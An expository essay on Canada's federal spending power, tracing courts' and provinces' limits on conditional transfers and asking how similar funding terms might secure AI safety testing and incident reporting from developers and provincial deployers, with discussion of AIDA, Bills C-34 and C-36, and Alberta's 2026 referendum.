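# Federal funding conditions as a tool for AI safety: Canada's transfers to provinces and what similar terms could secure from AI developers

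## What a funding condition is, and how much of AI Ottawa can regulate directly

A funding condition is a term that a government attaches to money it gives to a recipient such as another government, a company, a university or a charity. In exchange, the recipient might promise to meet a target, follow a rule or let the government inspect its accounts. National governments in federations use funding conditions because they tend to collect more tax than their own duties require, while provinces or states run the hospitals and schools. Since the Second World War, Canada's federal government ("Ottawa", after the capital) has used them to influence health care, welfare and education, although the provinces make most of the law in those fields.

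Governments could use the same technique for AI safety. They might want safety testing, in which the developer or an outside body carries out a structured evaluation of an AI system for dangerous abilities, failures or misuse. They might also want incident reporting, a duty to tell an authority about serious harm or a serious failure involving an AI system. Some of these duties would fall on developers, the organisations that train or substantially modify AI models, and others on deployers, such as the hospitals, school boards, agencies and firms that use AI systems.

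A government can sometimes pay for something it has no power to require. Parliament almost certainly could not pass a law on how provincial schools use AI tutors in class, but it could offer the provinces money to adopt the same rules. Whether Ottawa may lawfully make that offer is a constitutional question. Even a lawful condition achieves nothing if nobody wants the money, and whether a province needs it enough to accept and then keep its word depends on budgets and politics. Ottawa also has much less reason to pay for compliance where it can legislate, so we need to check how much of AI it can regulate directly.

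### The division of powers and the spending power

The Constitution Act, 1867 divides lawmaking by subject. Section 91 gives the federal Parliament a list that includes trade and commerce, taxation, banking and criminal law, and a residual power over matters the Act does not assign to the provinces. Section 92 gives the provinces hospitals, municipal institutions, local matters and "property and civil rights", which courts read broadly to include contracts, most employment and the regulation of professions. Section 93 also gives them education. None of these sections mentions computers, so a court reviewing an AI statute has to decide what the statute is mainly about and then find the matching subject.

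In 1937 Lord Atkin, writing for the London tribunal that then heard Canada's final appeals, compared the lists of federal and provincial powers to a ship's "watertight compartments". The Supreme Court of Canada has since relaxed this separation. It now accepts that one activity can have both a federal and a provincial side, so both governments may regulate it for their own purposes.

The federal spending power fits poorly with this scheme, because it is Parliament's claimed ability to pay for purposes on which it may not be able to legislate. No section of the Act expressly grants it. In *The Spending Power*, a background paper for Parliament, Dunsmuir (1991) traced the term's constitutional use to a federal position paper of June 1969. The constitutional scholar Peter Hogg inferred the power from Parliament's authority to levy taxes, to legislate on public property and to appropriate federal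 funds. Elmer Driedger, who was sceptical of the whole concept, thought Ottawa needed no special power, observing that the Salvation Army runs hospitals even though it cannot make laws about them.

Lawyers have disagreed for decades about the limits of this power. As Dunsmuir recounts, Bora Laskin and Gérard La Forest argued that Parliament could attach conditions to grants for any purpose, so long as the programme did not amount to legislation in a provincial field. Quebec's Tremblay Commission held that Parliament could not make grants in areas of exclusive provincial jurisdiction. Others took a middle position that allowed grants but not conditions. Canadian courts have mostly taken the permissive view, within limits.

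Several instruments carry the money:

- A conditional transfer is money that one government pays another on stated terms, and that the payer can withhold or recover if the recipient breaks them.
- A bilateral agreement is a signed funding agreement between Ottawa and one province or territory.
- A contribution agreement is a federal funding contract with a company or other body that ties payment to eligible costs, reports and audits. (A federal grant is looser: the recipient qualifies in advance and usually need not account for the spending afterwards.)

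Provinces have sometimes also been able to opt out with compensation, which means declining a federal programme while still receiving the equivalent money. In 1964 Ottawa offered this compensation as room to raise more provincial income tax, and only Quebec accepted.

### When a recipient accepts, and when it complies

In most cases, a recipient accepts a funding condition when the payment exceeds the cost of complying plus the value of the freedom it gives up. After signing, it complies only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain from breach. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that the funder imposes it.

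Suppose, with invented figures, that Ottawa offers a province $100 million a year if its school boards report every serious AI failure to a federal office. Staff and software would cost $30 million, and the provincial cabinet values its freedom to run a different scheme, or none, at $40 million. The province signs because the payment exceeds the combined $70 million. Once the money arrives, it could stop reporting and regain that $70 million in savings and freedom. Suppose the worst Ottawa can do is take back the year's payment. If the province thinks there is a 50% chance of that, the expected penalty is $50 million, and it gains by breaking the agreement. If it thinks the chance is 80%, the expected penalty is $80 million, and it keeps reporting.

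The break-even chance in this example is 70%, which is (*C* + *F*) divided by *P*. The province would still accept a smaller offer of $75 million, but Ottawa would then have to convince it that the chance of enforcement was above 93%. The funder's leverage is the difference between what a recipient would lose by refusing the money and what it would lose by meeting the conditions. That leverage helps persuade the recipient to sign, and later to keep complying when compliance becomes tiresome.

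Real governments do not keep such accounts, and *F* in particular is hard to observe, but it can be large. In 1975 Ottawa proposed that the provinces extend social services to Indigenous people, and offered to pay the full cost of services on reserves and a share of the cost elsewhere. According to Dunsmuir, no province accepted. Refusal can also harm a provincial government beyond the lost federal money, because its voters will see residents of other provinces enjoying a benefit that they lack. A province that joins risks Ottawa later withdrawing its funding and leaving the province to pay the whole bill for a popular programme.

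The penalty is also complicated. Withholding money for schools or hospitals carries political risks for the federal government too, which makes it less likely to do so. But a recipient in breach may be risking many future years of funding, which the one-year example leaves out.

### Federal powers that could reach AI

Ottawa has at least three plausible routes to regulating AI by ordinary statute. The Supreme Court has not ruled on an AI law under any of them, so the arguments below rely on analogy.

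Trade and commerce is the most obvious. Courts divide this power into two branches, one for trade that crosses provincial or national borders and a "general" branch for trade affecting the country as a whole. The leading case on the general branch is *General Motors v. City National Leasing* (1989), in which the Court upheld a right to sue under federal competition law. It asked five questions:

1. Does the provision belong to a general regulatory scheme?
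2. Does a regulatory agency oversee the scheme continuously?
3. Does the law deal with trade as a whole, as opposed to one industry?
4. Would the provinces, alone or together, lack the constitutional ability to enact it?
5. Would leaving out a province endanger the scheme elsewhere?

No single answer to these questions decides a case. The Court has applied them twice to securities regulation, both times in a "reference", in which a government asks a court for an advisory opinion. In 2011 it unanimously rejected a federal plan to regulate the whole securities business. Most of the proposed act dealt with the day-to-day conduct of brokers and issuers, which provinces had supervised for decades. The judges accepted that some goals were beyond the provinces, such as containing risks that could spread through the entire financial system, because any province could leave a joint scheme. Ottawa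 then drafted a narrower act aimed at systemic risk, as part of a cooperative arrangement with willing provinces, and the Court upheld it in 2018.

An AI statute would do well on some of these points, because nearly every industry uses the technology and Parliament can create an agency. Provincial inability is harder to show. Ontario could require developers to test their models before sale, and all ten provinces could agree on a common rule. But they could not guarantee that none of them would later withdraw, and a model hosted in the most permissive province is immediately available in the rest of the country. The Court accepted similar reasoning for systemic financial risk. That reasoning is much weaker for a detailed code on how an insurer in Halifax or a clinic in Regina uses the software it buys. The securities opinions suggest that a narrower federal AI law is more likely to be upheld.

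Criminal law offers a second route. A valid criminal law needs a prohibition, a penalty and a criminal law purpose, such as protecting health, safety or security. Parliament has used this power well beyond the *Criminal Code*, to control toxic substances, tobacco advertising and firearms. In the *Reference re Genetic Non-Discrimination Act* (2020), the Court upheld, by five to four, a statute that forbids anyone to demand a genetic test, or its results, as a condition of a contract or service. Three judges in the majority found that Parliament had responded to a reasoned apprehension of harm to autonomy, privacy, equality and health, while the other two relied on health alone. The dissenters found that the law was about contracts and services, and so about property and civil rights.

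A ban on releasing an AI model with known dangerous abilities would fit this power fairly well, but broad administrative duties would fit less well. In the *Reference re Assisted Human Reproduction Act* (2010), a bare majority limited the power by striking down many federal rules on fertility treatment and related research because they regulated medical practice, which is a provincial responsibility.

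The national concern doctrine is the most ambitious route because it gives Parliament lasting authority over a whole matter. In its 2021 carbon pricing reference, the Court upheld a federal minimum price on greenhouse gas emissions by six votes to three. Ottawa had to show that the matter concerned the country as a whole, that it was single, distinctive and indivisible, and that the resulting loss of provincial power was acceptable. Part of the proof was that the provinces could not deal with the matter on their own, since one province's refusal to price carbon would gravely harm the others. The Court also insisted on defining the matter narrowly, so Parliament gained authority over minimum national standards for the carbon price, not over emissions in general.

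"Artificial intelligence" would surely fail that test. Benoît Pelletier, a University of Ottawa law professor and former Quebec minister of intergovernmental affairs, argued in Policy Options in 2023 that AI is a mixture of federal and provincial matters without the required singleness, and that it is hard to show that the provinces could not deal with it. A federal lawyer would respond by narrowing the subject, perhaps to severe risks from the most capable models, where one province's neglect could injure people in all the others. The carbon case supports that response somewhat, though judges have used this doctrine sparingly.

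### The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

Ottawa has tried to legislate once, with the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), the third part of Bill C-27, which the government introduced on 16 June 2022. Those responsible for a "high-impact" AI system would have had to assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased output, monitor whether their measures worked, and publish a plain-language description of the system. They would also have had to notify the minister if the system caused, or was likely to cause, material harm, a form of incident reporting required directly by law. The minister could have ordered audits and, in serious cases, a halt to a system's use. Separate offences covered conduct such as knowingly making available a system likely to cause serious harm. The largest fines would have reached $25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue.

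The bill as tabled left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations. After heavy criticism, the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent draft amendments to the House of Commons industry committee. These included an initial list of high-impact systems, such as those for employment decisions, health care and content moderation, and new duties for general-purpose systems. The committee began reviewing the bill clause by clause in April 2024 but never finished. C-27 lapsed when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued on 6 January 2025.

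Pelletier argued in Policy Options that AIDA was constitutional because its aims matched federal powers. The federal power over trade and commerce covered regulating trade in AI systems and the data they generate, he argued, and the criminal law power covered prohibiting conduct that could seriously harm people. He considered AI a matter of "dual aspect", which both levels of government can regulate, and thought C-27's AI provisions were so modest that Quebec and the other provinces kept all the room they needed. His view carries some weight because he was a politician who had spent years defending Quebec's jurisdiction.

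The argument faces a difficulty because Pelletier doubted that anyone could show provincial inability for the purposes of national concern, and satisfying the *General Motors* questions requires showing something very similar. The other branch of the trade power avoids this difficulty. AIDA's central duties applied to activities "carried out in the course of international or interprovincial trade and commerce", and a law confined to cross-border trade does not have to satisfy those questions.

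The opposing case starts from the list of high-impact systems. Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer, warned in a paper for the Macdonald-Laurier Institute (2024) that AIDA "may intrude on or overlap with provincial jurisdiction". According to his description of the amendments, the employment category covered every stage from recruitment to dismissal, and most employment law is provincial. Systems on the initial list counted as high-impact even if no one had shown a risk of harm. Sookman objected mainly to the cost and overreach, but this also matters constitutionally, because a rule that depends less on harm looks less like criminal law and more like ordinary regulation of contracts and services. AIDA also left its main obligations to later regulations, with no guiding principles from Parliament, so a court would have had little to judge.

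Pelletier and Sookman were partly assessing different versions of the bill, since Pelletier wrote before the committee had the draft amendments. Each has a point about the version he read. AIDA's core, which covered developers who sell across provincial borders, was probably valid. Its application to hiring and health care was much more open to challenge, and no court will now settle the matter.

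### Bills C-34 and C-36

No replacement for the Act is in sight. *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act replacement unlikely under new national AI strategy* (Mach, 2026) reports that when the government published its "AI for All" strategy on 4 June 2026, lawyers expected AI provisions to be spread across several laws. One of them, Max Jarvie of Davies Ward Phillips & Vineberg, said the strategy had far less on how companies develop AI than on harms from its use. He called this "a legislative gap that I think has been deliberately chosen" to keep Canada at the front of AI development. If Jarvie is right, the gap is due more to industrial policy than to the provincial powers in section 92.

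Two bills now contain most of the proposed federal AI rules. One is Bill C-34, dated 10 June 2026, which would impose duties on AI chatbot services. According to the Government of Canada's official summary, *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, providers would have to build in protections for children and reduce the risk that a chatbot communicates harmful content or behaves harmfully. They would also need emergency measures for users in crisis and would have to publish digital safety plans explaining how they comply. A new Digital Safety Commission could audit them, issue orders and impose penalties. These duties would bind some of the largest AI companies with no funding involved. However, they concern conversations with users, and the summary includes no duty to test a model for dangerous abilities before release.

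The bill leaves roughly 50 key decisions to cabinet and the future commission, according to *Regulator First, Rules Later* by University of Ottawa law professor Michael Geist (2026). *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) reports that Jacob Mantle, a Conservative member, cited government estimates during the October debates that the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to start work. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, the founder of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step whose effect depends on the details, in *Feds' AI bill good 'first step' but safety advocates say more work needed* (The Canadian Press, 2026). As of 5 December 2026, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to take up amendments in the new year, according to *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*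 (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026). The government has a majority, so the minister will decide which amendments pass.

Bill C-36, introduced on 15 June 2026, would replace the federal privacy law for the private sector. It contains no AI statute, but the law firm Gowling WLG points to section 63, which covers automated decisions. When a system makes a prediction, recommendation or decision that could have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, the organisation would have to explain on request which kinds of personal information the system used, where that information came from and which factors mattered most. The person could also put their case to an employee able to review the decision. These rights would help someone turned down by a lender's software, but they would give a regulator little information about whether the underlying model is dangerous. In late July, the Parliament of Canada's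 page for *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* showed the bill at second reading with no debate yet. In late October, Geist (2026), in *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 280*, still counted privacy reform among the digital bills before Parliament.

### Developers and deployers

Both bills target organisations that deal with the public across the country. C-36 applies mainly to personal information that an organisation handles "in the course of commercial activities", as quoted in Hicks Morley's *Canada Tables Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026). Canada's existing privacy law uses the same test, which leaves most of what public hospitals and schools do to provincial law. At the C-34 hearings, Charlotte Moore Hepburn, a doctor at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, urged members to pair the bill with education for young people about the online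 world and more mental health services. MediaPolicy.ca expected the idea to go nowhere, partly because the provinces regulate both.

Ottawa can directly regulate some of what public bodies do, as well as companies. It regulates banks, airlines and telephone companies whatever software they use. It also licenses medical devices, including AI software sold for diagnosis, and since 2019 federal law has required hospitals to report serious medical device incidents to Health Canada. So Parliament can place a reporting duty on a provincial hospital when the duty concerns a product it already regulates for safety. Its authority is much weaker over when a doctor may rely on a chatbot, which AI tools a school board may buy, or how a law society disciplines a lawyer who cites invented cases.

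Direct federal authority is therefore more plausible over developers that sell nationally than over the way provincial hospitals, schools and professions use AI. Ottawa could probably pass a statute requiring developers to test their systems and report incidents, so a funding condition on them would mostly substitute for a law it has chosen not to pass. Funding may be its main tool for influencing provincial deployers. Pelletier wrote in 2023 that the spending power was not at issue in C-27, which set rules but involved no spending, but that Ottawa could one day use that power to support its interventions in AI.

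## How Canadian courts and provinces have limited federal conditions

Pelletier's remark assumes that Ottawa may lawfully attach terms to money it spends in provincial fields. The Supreme Court has never struck down a condition on a federal grant to a province, but it has also never fully explained why such conditions are valid. Much federal funding depends on the answer, since *Untangling the Gordian Knot* (Bouthillier, 2024) puts conditional transfers at about 78% of major federal payments to provinces. Provincial governments have mostly stayed out of court and instead sought protection through constitutional amendments and written understandings with Ottawa. Quebec and Alberta have also passed statutes that stop their cities and universities from signing federal agreements without provincial permission.

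### The 1937 unemployment insurance reference

Both sides still cite the oldest case. In 1935, during the Depression, R. B. Bennett's government passed the Employment and Social Insurance Act, which required employers and workers in many industries to pay into a federal fund for workers who lost their jobs. Bennett lost the election that autumn, and Mackenzie King's new government asked the Supreme Court whether the Act was valid. A majority ruled in 1936 that it was not. Lord Atkin and his colleagues on the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London agreed in January 1937.

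Defenders of the Act argued that Parliament could use its powers over taxation and public property to collect a tax and give the money to the unemployed. Lord Atkin agreed that Ottawa could build up a fund from taxes and contribute it to "individuals, corporations or public authorities", in a passage later reprinted in Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau's *Federal-Provincial Grants and the Spending Power of Parliament* (1969). But he warned that a statute disposing of federal money might still be a law about a provincial subject. Otherwise, as Bouthillier quotes him, Ottawa would have "an easy passage into the provincial domain". The Act failed because compulsory insurance changed the terms of employment, which fall under property and civil rights.

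The case before the tribunal did not involve a conditional grant. Employers and workers had to contribute, so the ruling can be read as applying only to compulsory schemes, or as a broader warning about regulation presented as a gift. An opinion in the Supreme Court the year before, which Pierre Trudeau also reprinted, was more favourable to conditions. Under its reasoning, Parliament could give money to people or organisations on any terms it chose, because they could always refuse it. In 1940 a constitutional amendment added unemployment insurance to the federal powers listed in section 91, which gave Ottawa its programme without anyone having to settle exactly what Lord Atkin had meant.

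### Winterhaven Stables and YMHA v Brown

Winterhaven Stables, an Alberta company, brought the most direct challenge to conditional transfers. It argued that its federal income tax was invalid because Ottawa used the proceeds to push provinces into federally designed health, welfare and education programmes. Dunsmuir quotes the judgment's summary of the company's argument, which was that Canada had "unconstitutionally coerced the provinces" through "the powers of its purse". The Alberta Court of Appeal rejected this argument in 1988, holding that Parliament could set conditions provided that they did not "amount in fact to a regulation or control" of something outside federal authority. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

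A year later the Supreme Court touched on the subject in *YMHA Jewish Community Centre of Winnipeg v. Brown* (1989). Workers on a job creation project, which the community centre sponsored with federal support, claimed wages under Manitoba's labour law. The centre's case relied partly on the federal character of the scheme, but the Court held that provincial labour law still applied. It repeated La Forest's view that spending is valid unless it is in substance legislation on a provincial matter, and added that a decision to fund a project does not by itself show an intention to take over every aspect of it.

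That second point matters for any federal contract with an AI developer. Suppose Ottawa pays a Winnipeg company to build a diagnostic model and requires outside safety testing. The company would still have to follow Manitoba's rules on employment and health records, and Ottawa could not use an ordinary grant to excuse it from them. *YMHA* did not settle when a grant's terms would go too far, because the workers' claim did not require an answer.

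### The Canada Assistance Plan reference

The 1991 reference concerned whether Ottawa could reduce a payment. Under the Canada Assistance Plan, a 1966 federal statute, Ottawa paid half of each province's eligible spending on welfare and social services. In 1990 it decided to save money by limiting growth in its contributions to 5% a year for two years in provinces that did not receive equalization (the federal payments that support poorer provincial governments). The limit initially affected British Columbia, Alberta and Ontario.

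In a hypothetical province whose eligible costs rose from $1,000 million to $1,200 million in a year, the old formula would have raised the federal half from $500 million to $600 million. With the limit, the payment would have risen only to $525 million, reducing the federal share to just under 44%. The province would have had to find the other $75 million or cut benefits.

British Columbia asked its Court of Appeal whether Ottawa could do this, and whether Ottawa's earlier conduct had created a legitimate expectation that it would not change the deal without the province's consent. The province won on both points but lost on both in the Supreme Court. Dunsmuir explains that the result depended on the 50% formula being in the federal statute, while the agreement merely referred to whatever contributions the statute authorised. Parliament could therefore change the payment by amending the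 statute. The doctrine of legitimate expectations might at most have entitled the province to consultation, and courts do not apply it to lawmaking.

Manitoba made the broader argument that the principle of federalism required judges to supervise federal spending to protect provincial autonomy. The Court replied that "supervision of the spending power is not a separate head of judicial review." Withholding money that Ottawa had previously granted did not amount to regulating the activity the money supported, even if the province felt the effects.

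So a province that relies on federal money has little legal protection if Parliament changes its mind. In the invented example of a $100 million offer for AI incident reporting, the province's costs were $70 million in staff, software and lost freedom. Suppose Ottawa might later halve the payment while voters insist on keeping the service. The province should reject the offer if it thinks the chance of that cut is above 60%, because the expected payment would then be less than $70 million. A cautious province would therefore want more money at the start or an easy way to withdraw.

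A province might also want the payment formula in the agreement itself. Bouthillier suggests that courts might then be able to reach a different result, and notes that in 1976 the Supreme Court thought an intergovernmental agreement could be binding and that a government could sue over it. But under the same line of cases, an agreement cannot prevent a legislature from passing an inconsistent law. It is uncertain whether a court would award a province damages afterwards.

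### Later remarks and the 2023 Impact Assessment Act reference

In *Finlay v. Canada* (1993), the Court considered how strictly a province must follow federal terms. Robert Finlay, a Manitoba welfare recipient, objected that the province was recovering past overpayments from his benefits and leaving him with less than he needed. He argued that this broke the Canada Assistance Plan's conditions and made the federal payments unlawful. An earlier ruling had allowed him to bring the case even though he was not a party to the agreement. A majority decided against him because substantial compliance was enough and the conditions were "not designed to dictate the precise terms of the provincial legislation" (quoted in Bouthillier). A funder that wants exact performance, such as an incident report within 72 hours, would be wise to say so explicitly.

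The Court has since described conditional health funding as an accepted part of Canadian government, notably in *Eldridge* (1997) and *Chaoulli* (2005). These remarks support Ottawa's position, but neither case depended on the limits of the spending power. In 2008, when trade unions challenged Ottawa's use of employment insurance money, the Court again found it unnecessary to decide what those limits are.

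A better opportunity seemed to come in March 2023, at the hearing on the federal Impact Assessment Act, which governs the review of mines, dams and other large projects. According to Jesse Hartery, a constitutional lawyer writing in Policy Options, Justice Nicholas Kasirer pointed to a reference to federal spending in the Act and asked how far the spending power extended. Counsel for Ottawa conceded that the answer would probably depend on the facts of a particular case, and asked the Court to leave the question for a later case.

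In October 2023, the Supreme Court of Canada ruled five to two in *Reference re Impact Assessment Act* to uphold only the part of the Act covering projects that federal bodies carry out or finance on federal land or outside Canada. The two dissenting judges would have upheld the whole Act. The majority said it would need a concrete dispute to rule on federal spending. Writing after the ruling, Bouthillier found that Canadian courts still had no guidelines for telling a permissible condition from disguised legislation.

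In November 2024, the Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *Quebec v. Pekuakamiulnuatsh Takuhikan* made funding agreements somewhat more enforceable. A First Nation had run its police force under agreements with Ottawa and Quebec that left it with repeated deficits. The Court held that Quebec had failed to negotiate the funding in good faith and ordered it to pay about $768,000. Part of the reasoning depended on the Crown's special obligations to Indigenous peoples, so a province or an AI company could not assume the same result, but the duty of good faith in contracts applies more generally.

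### The rival theories

Peter Hogg gave the best-known defence of the permissive view in his textbook *Constitutional Law of Canada*. He distinguished compulsory regulation, which requires legislative power, from spending, lending and contracting, where the other party either owes nothing or takes on obligations voluntarily. On this view, a province that promises to publish data on AI failures in exchange for money takes on that obligation voluntarily, much as a builder does by agreeing to finish a bridge.

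Hogg's theory fits the decided cases well. Employers could not escape the 1935 insurance scheme, but British Columbia could have stayed out of the Canada Assistance Plan. The difficulty is in calling a province's acceptance "voluntary". Federal transfers supplied 21% of the Quebec government's revenue in 2023–24, by Bouthillier's calculation. Residents of a province that refuses a programme also still pay the federal taxes that fund it elsewhere. When Ottawa offered to share hospital costs in 1957, several provinces fiercely opposed conditional grants, but none felt able to refuse. Quebec joined last, in 1961. Hogg himself acknowledged that such grants had caused "a substantial shift in the distribution of power within confederation".

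A defender of federal conditions could reply that a tempting offer is not a legal command. Provinces can indeed refuse, as every province did with Ottawa's 1975 offer on social services for Indigenous people. But this reply also implies that no sum of money could make a condition unlawful. Anyone who finds that implausible must accept that the size of a payment can affect whether its conditions are valid.

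Bouthillier proposes that Canadian judges borrow from American cases on financial coercion and consider how much of a province's budget is at stake and whether the province runs a surplus or a deficit. This test would account for the pressure on poorer provinces, but it could make the same reporting duty lawful in Alberta and unlawful in New Brunswick, and the result might change from year to year with the price of oil. His alternative, drawn from Spain, is for judges to examine how intrusive the terms are and to allow more detailed terms where Ottawa already has some authority. That seems easier to apply to AI. Terms on the safety of a medical device could then go further than terms on how teachers use a chatbot in class.

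La Forest's intermediate position, which the Court repeated in *YMHA*, comes closest to what Canadian courts have said. A judge applying it would look past the label on the payment, much as judges do when they decide what any statute is mainly about. The courts have not said what they would look for, but the cases suggest it would probably matter whether the terms cover only what the money buys, whether they bind people who never accepted any of it, and whether a breach leads to a lost payment or a fine.

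A federal grant that requires a hospital to report failures of the AI systems it bought with the money resembles an ordinary audit term. A transfer that obliged a province to impose the same duty on every private clinic and insurer would look much more like legislation. Even so, federal conditions can presumably go quite far before they count as legislation, because Ottawa has for decades penalised provinces whose doctors charge patients extra for insured care, and judges have referred to that arrangement with approval.

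Quebec governments have taken the strictest position, that of the Tremblay Commission, which rules out even unconditional federal grants in provincial fields. In Hartery's account of the argument, spending public money requires legislation, neither level of government may legislate on subjects that belong exclusively to the other, and the Supreme Court has said that a government may not do indirectly what it cannot do directly. The argument also has some historical support. At the Quebec Conference of 1864, delegates drafting the terms of Confederation rejected a proposal to give the central parliament power over grants to local governments.

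Hartery goes further and reads the 1937 decision as effectively holding that no such federal power exists. This is hard to reconcile with Lord Atkin's statement that, as a general proposition, nobody could deny Ottawa's ability to make contributions to public authorities. Hartery is more convincing on the later cases. He cites Andrée Lajoie, a law professor at the Université de Montréal, who argues that the Supreme Court's favourable remarks since 1989 were incidental and do not bind later courts. Even the reply to Manitoba in 1991 went beyond the two questions that British Columbia had asked. The courts have therefore not decisively rejected the Quebec position, though it would probably lose if a province argued it today.

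According to Hartery, Pierre Trudeau favoured limits such as a ban on conditions when he taught constitutional law in Quebec. As prime minister, he defended the permissive view in the 1969 working paper. The paper also showed that programmes based largely on the spending power cost $3.4 billion in 1968–69, almost a third of the federal budget.

The theories differ in how they would treat a federal payment to an AI company.

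| View | Payment to a province | Payment to a private company |
|---|---|---|
| A condition is a voluntary obligation (Hogg) | Valid, however badly the province needs the money | Valid for the same reason, and refusal is usually more realistic |
| Spending is valid unless it is in substance legislation (La Forest, Laskin) | Valid unless the terms really regulate a provincial subject | Same test, and provincial law continues to bind the company |
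| Grants are valid but conditions are not | Valid only if the province may spend the money freely | Unclear, because a company has no lawmaking autonomy to protect |
| No federal spending in provincial fields (Quebec) | Invalid, even without conditions | Invalid if the purpose is provincial, valid if it is federal |

Quebec's objection to payments that bypass the province rested on different grounds from its complaint about shared-cost programmes. As Pierre Trudeau pointed out, a payment to a person or institution does not force a province to start a new programme or rearrange its budget. Nor do residents pay for a benefit that their own government has refused. Quebec replied that a single government could coordinate related programmes better than two. That is a reasonable argument about family allowances or student aid. It has less force for a developer selling the same model in all ten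 provinces, where Ottawa probably has some legislative power anyway. (Australian judges have been more demanding about federal payments to private bodies than about grants to states.)

### Meech Lake, Charlottetown and the Social Union agreement

Since the courts left the limits vague, governments tried to set their own. The 1969 paper offered the provinces a compromise, which Dunsmuir summarises. Ottawa would need a broad national consensus before starting a new conditional programme in a provincial field. If a provincial legislature declined to take part, Ottawa would pay an equivalent amount per head directly to the province's residents. This dealt with the complaint about taxation without benefit, but provincial governments wanted the money paid to their treasuries.

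The Meech Lake Accord of 1987 proposed a section 106A, which would have required the federal government to pay reasonable compensation to the government of any province that stayed out of a new shared-cost programme in an area of exclusive provincial jurisdiction, so long as the province ran its own programme compatible with the national objectives. The accord lapsed in June 1990 because Manitoba and Newfoundland had not ratified it. The Charlottetown Accord included a similar compensation requirement. It would also have let governments protect an intergovernmental agreement from unilateral change for five years, in response to the kind of cut that British Columbia had just challenged in court and lost. Canadians rejected the accord in a referendum in October 1992.

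Requiring a compatible programme gives Ottawa much more leverage. Under section 106A, a province that refused $100 million for AI incident reporting would still have received reasonable compensation, but only if it ran a reporting scheme of its own. Ottawa would have set the general aim but not the details. Without that requirement, the province could spend the full sum on roads and would lose nothing by refusing the federal terms.

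In February 1999 Ottawa and every province except Quebec signed the Social Union Framework Agreement, a political document with no constitutional force. Ottawa promised not to introduce new conditional transfers for health care, post-secondary education, social assistance or social services without the agreement of a majority of provincial governments. The six least populous provinces could therefore have approved a programme for everyone. Each province could design its own programme to meet the shared objectives. For new national programmes that paid individuals or organisations directly, Ottawa promised only three months' notice and an offer to consult.

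A university or non-profit that received AI funding in those fields would therefore have fallen under the weaker procedure. Even the stronger procedure has lost influence in practice. Bouthillier found that the agreement had no significant effect on health policy, and that after 2015 Ottawa returned to negotiating with provinces one at a time. Ten premiers have difficulty holding a common position when each can get new money by signing first. Quebec has often stayed outside these arrangements or obtained separate terms, as it later did on child care.

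### Provincial laws on agreements with Ottawa

Ottawa can also bypass a provincial government and make its offer directly to a city, school board or university. Quebec has blocked much of this with its Act respecting the Ministère du Conseil exécutif, known as M-30. The Act requires municipal bodies, school bodies, universities and many other public agencies to get provincial authorisation before signing an agreement with the federal government or one of its agencies. It also covers some non-profits that get more than half of their funding from Quebec. An agreement signed without authorisation may have no legal effect. Quebec can exempt whole classes of agreement, as it has for many research grants.

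Ottawa set up the $4 billion Housing Accelerator Fund to pay municipalities that changed their zoning rules and approved homes more quickly. In most of the country, the federal housing agency dealt directly with municipalities. Before Calgary got its agreement, worth about $228 million, the federal housing minister told the mayor he would not approve the application unless the city allowed denser housing.

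Quebec's cities could not make such a deal with Ottawa on their own, so in October 2023 Ottawa reached a single agreement with the province. Each government contributed $900 million, and Ottawa's contribution was 22.5% of the national fund, roughly Quebec's share of the Canadian population. Quebec took charge of distributing the money. Ottawa got matching funds and a commitment to build, but gave up the chance to bargain with each mayor over zoning. The result was close to opting out with compensation, and it did not require a constitutional amendment.

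Alberta's Provincial Priorities Act follows the same approach. Premier Danielle Smith's government introduced it in April 2024, after the Calgary deal, and brought it into force in April 2025. "Provincial entities", including municipalities, school boards, health authorities, universities and colleges, must get provincial approval before they make, amend, extend or renew an agreement with a federal body. An agreement without the required approval is invalid. If Calgary negotiated its housing agreement today, the provincial cabinet could refuse the zoning terms, ask for changes or let the city lose the money. As in Quebec, regulations can exempt some agreements.

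Universities worried that a province might use this power to choose which research Ottawa could support. The same power could affect AI safety terms. If Ottawa offered the University of Alberta $20 million for an AI laboratory on condition that outside evaluators test its models before release, the university would need the province's approval to accept, unless an exemption applied. A private developer could sign the same contract without that approval because an ordinary company is not a provincial entity.

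These laws are fairly secure legally. Provinces create municipalities and have authority over education, so they can normally decide what contracts cities and universities may sign. The laws do not stop Ottawa from paying individual researchers or offering a tax credit. But they bring the province into the negotiation, and it may object to federal involvement even when the city or university would gladly accept every term.

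### Alberta's vote on opting out

Alberta also considered going much further than Meech Lake. On 19 October 2026 it held a referendum on ten questions, the most prominent of which was whether the province should remain in Canada. In Question 8, as it appears in Elections Alberta's *Unofficial Results* (2026), the province asked voters whether they supported its government's "working with the governments of other willing provinces to amend the Canadian Constitution". The amendment would let a province leave federal programmes in its own areas of responsibility, including schooling, health and social services, and still receive all the federal money attached to them. In effect, a province that opted out could use the money in its own social programmes.

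Unlike section 106A, the question did not mention a compatible provincial programme. Under such an amendment, Alberta could have refused the safety terms of a new federal transfer for AI in hospitals or schools and kept the payment, which would have left the federal government with almost no leverage.

Early results favoured several constitutional proposals. *Some referendum questions flip to ‘no’ as the count continues in Alberta* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported that the "no" side had pulled ahead by 22 October, with counting still under way. Elections Alberta's *Referendum Official Results* (2026), released on 29 October, gave the final count. On Question 8, 1,183,982 people voted no (57.6%) and 873,059 voted yes (42.4%). All four constitutional proposals failed. *Alberta referendum official results* (Lavallee-Koenig, 2026) reported that 74.9% chose to stay in Canada on the separation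 question.

The proposal won less support than the one to give provincial laws priority over conflicting federal laws, which received 44.2%. Support also varied within Alberta: 17% voted yes in the central Edmonton district of Edmonton-Strathcona, compared with 69% in rural Drumheller-Stettler. The vote does not show why people opposed opting out. Some may have valued federal programmes, while others may have rejected anything that appeared beside a question on separation.

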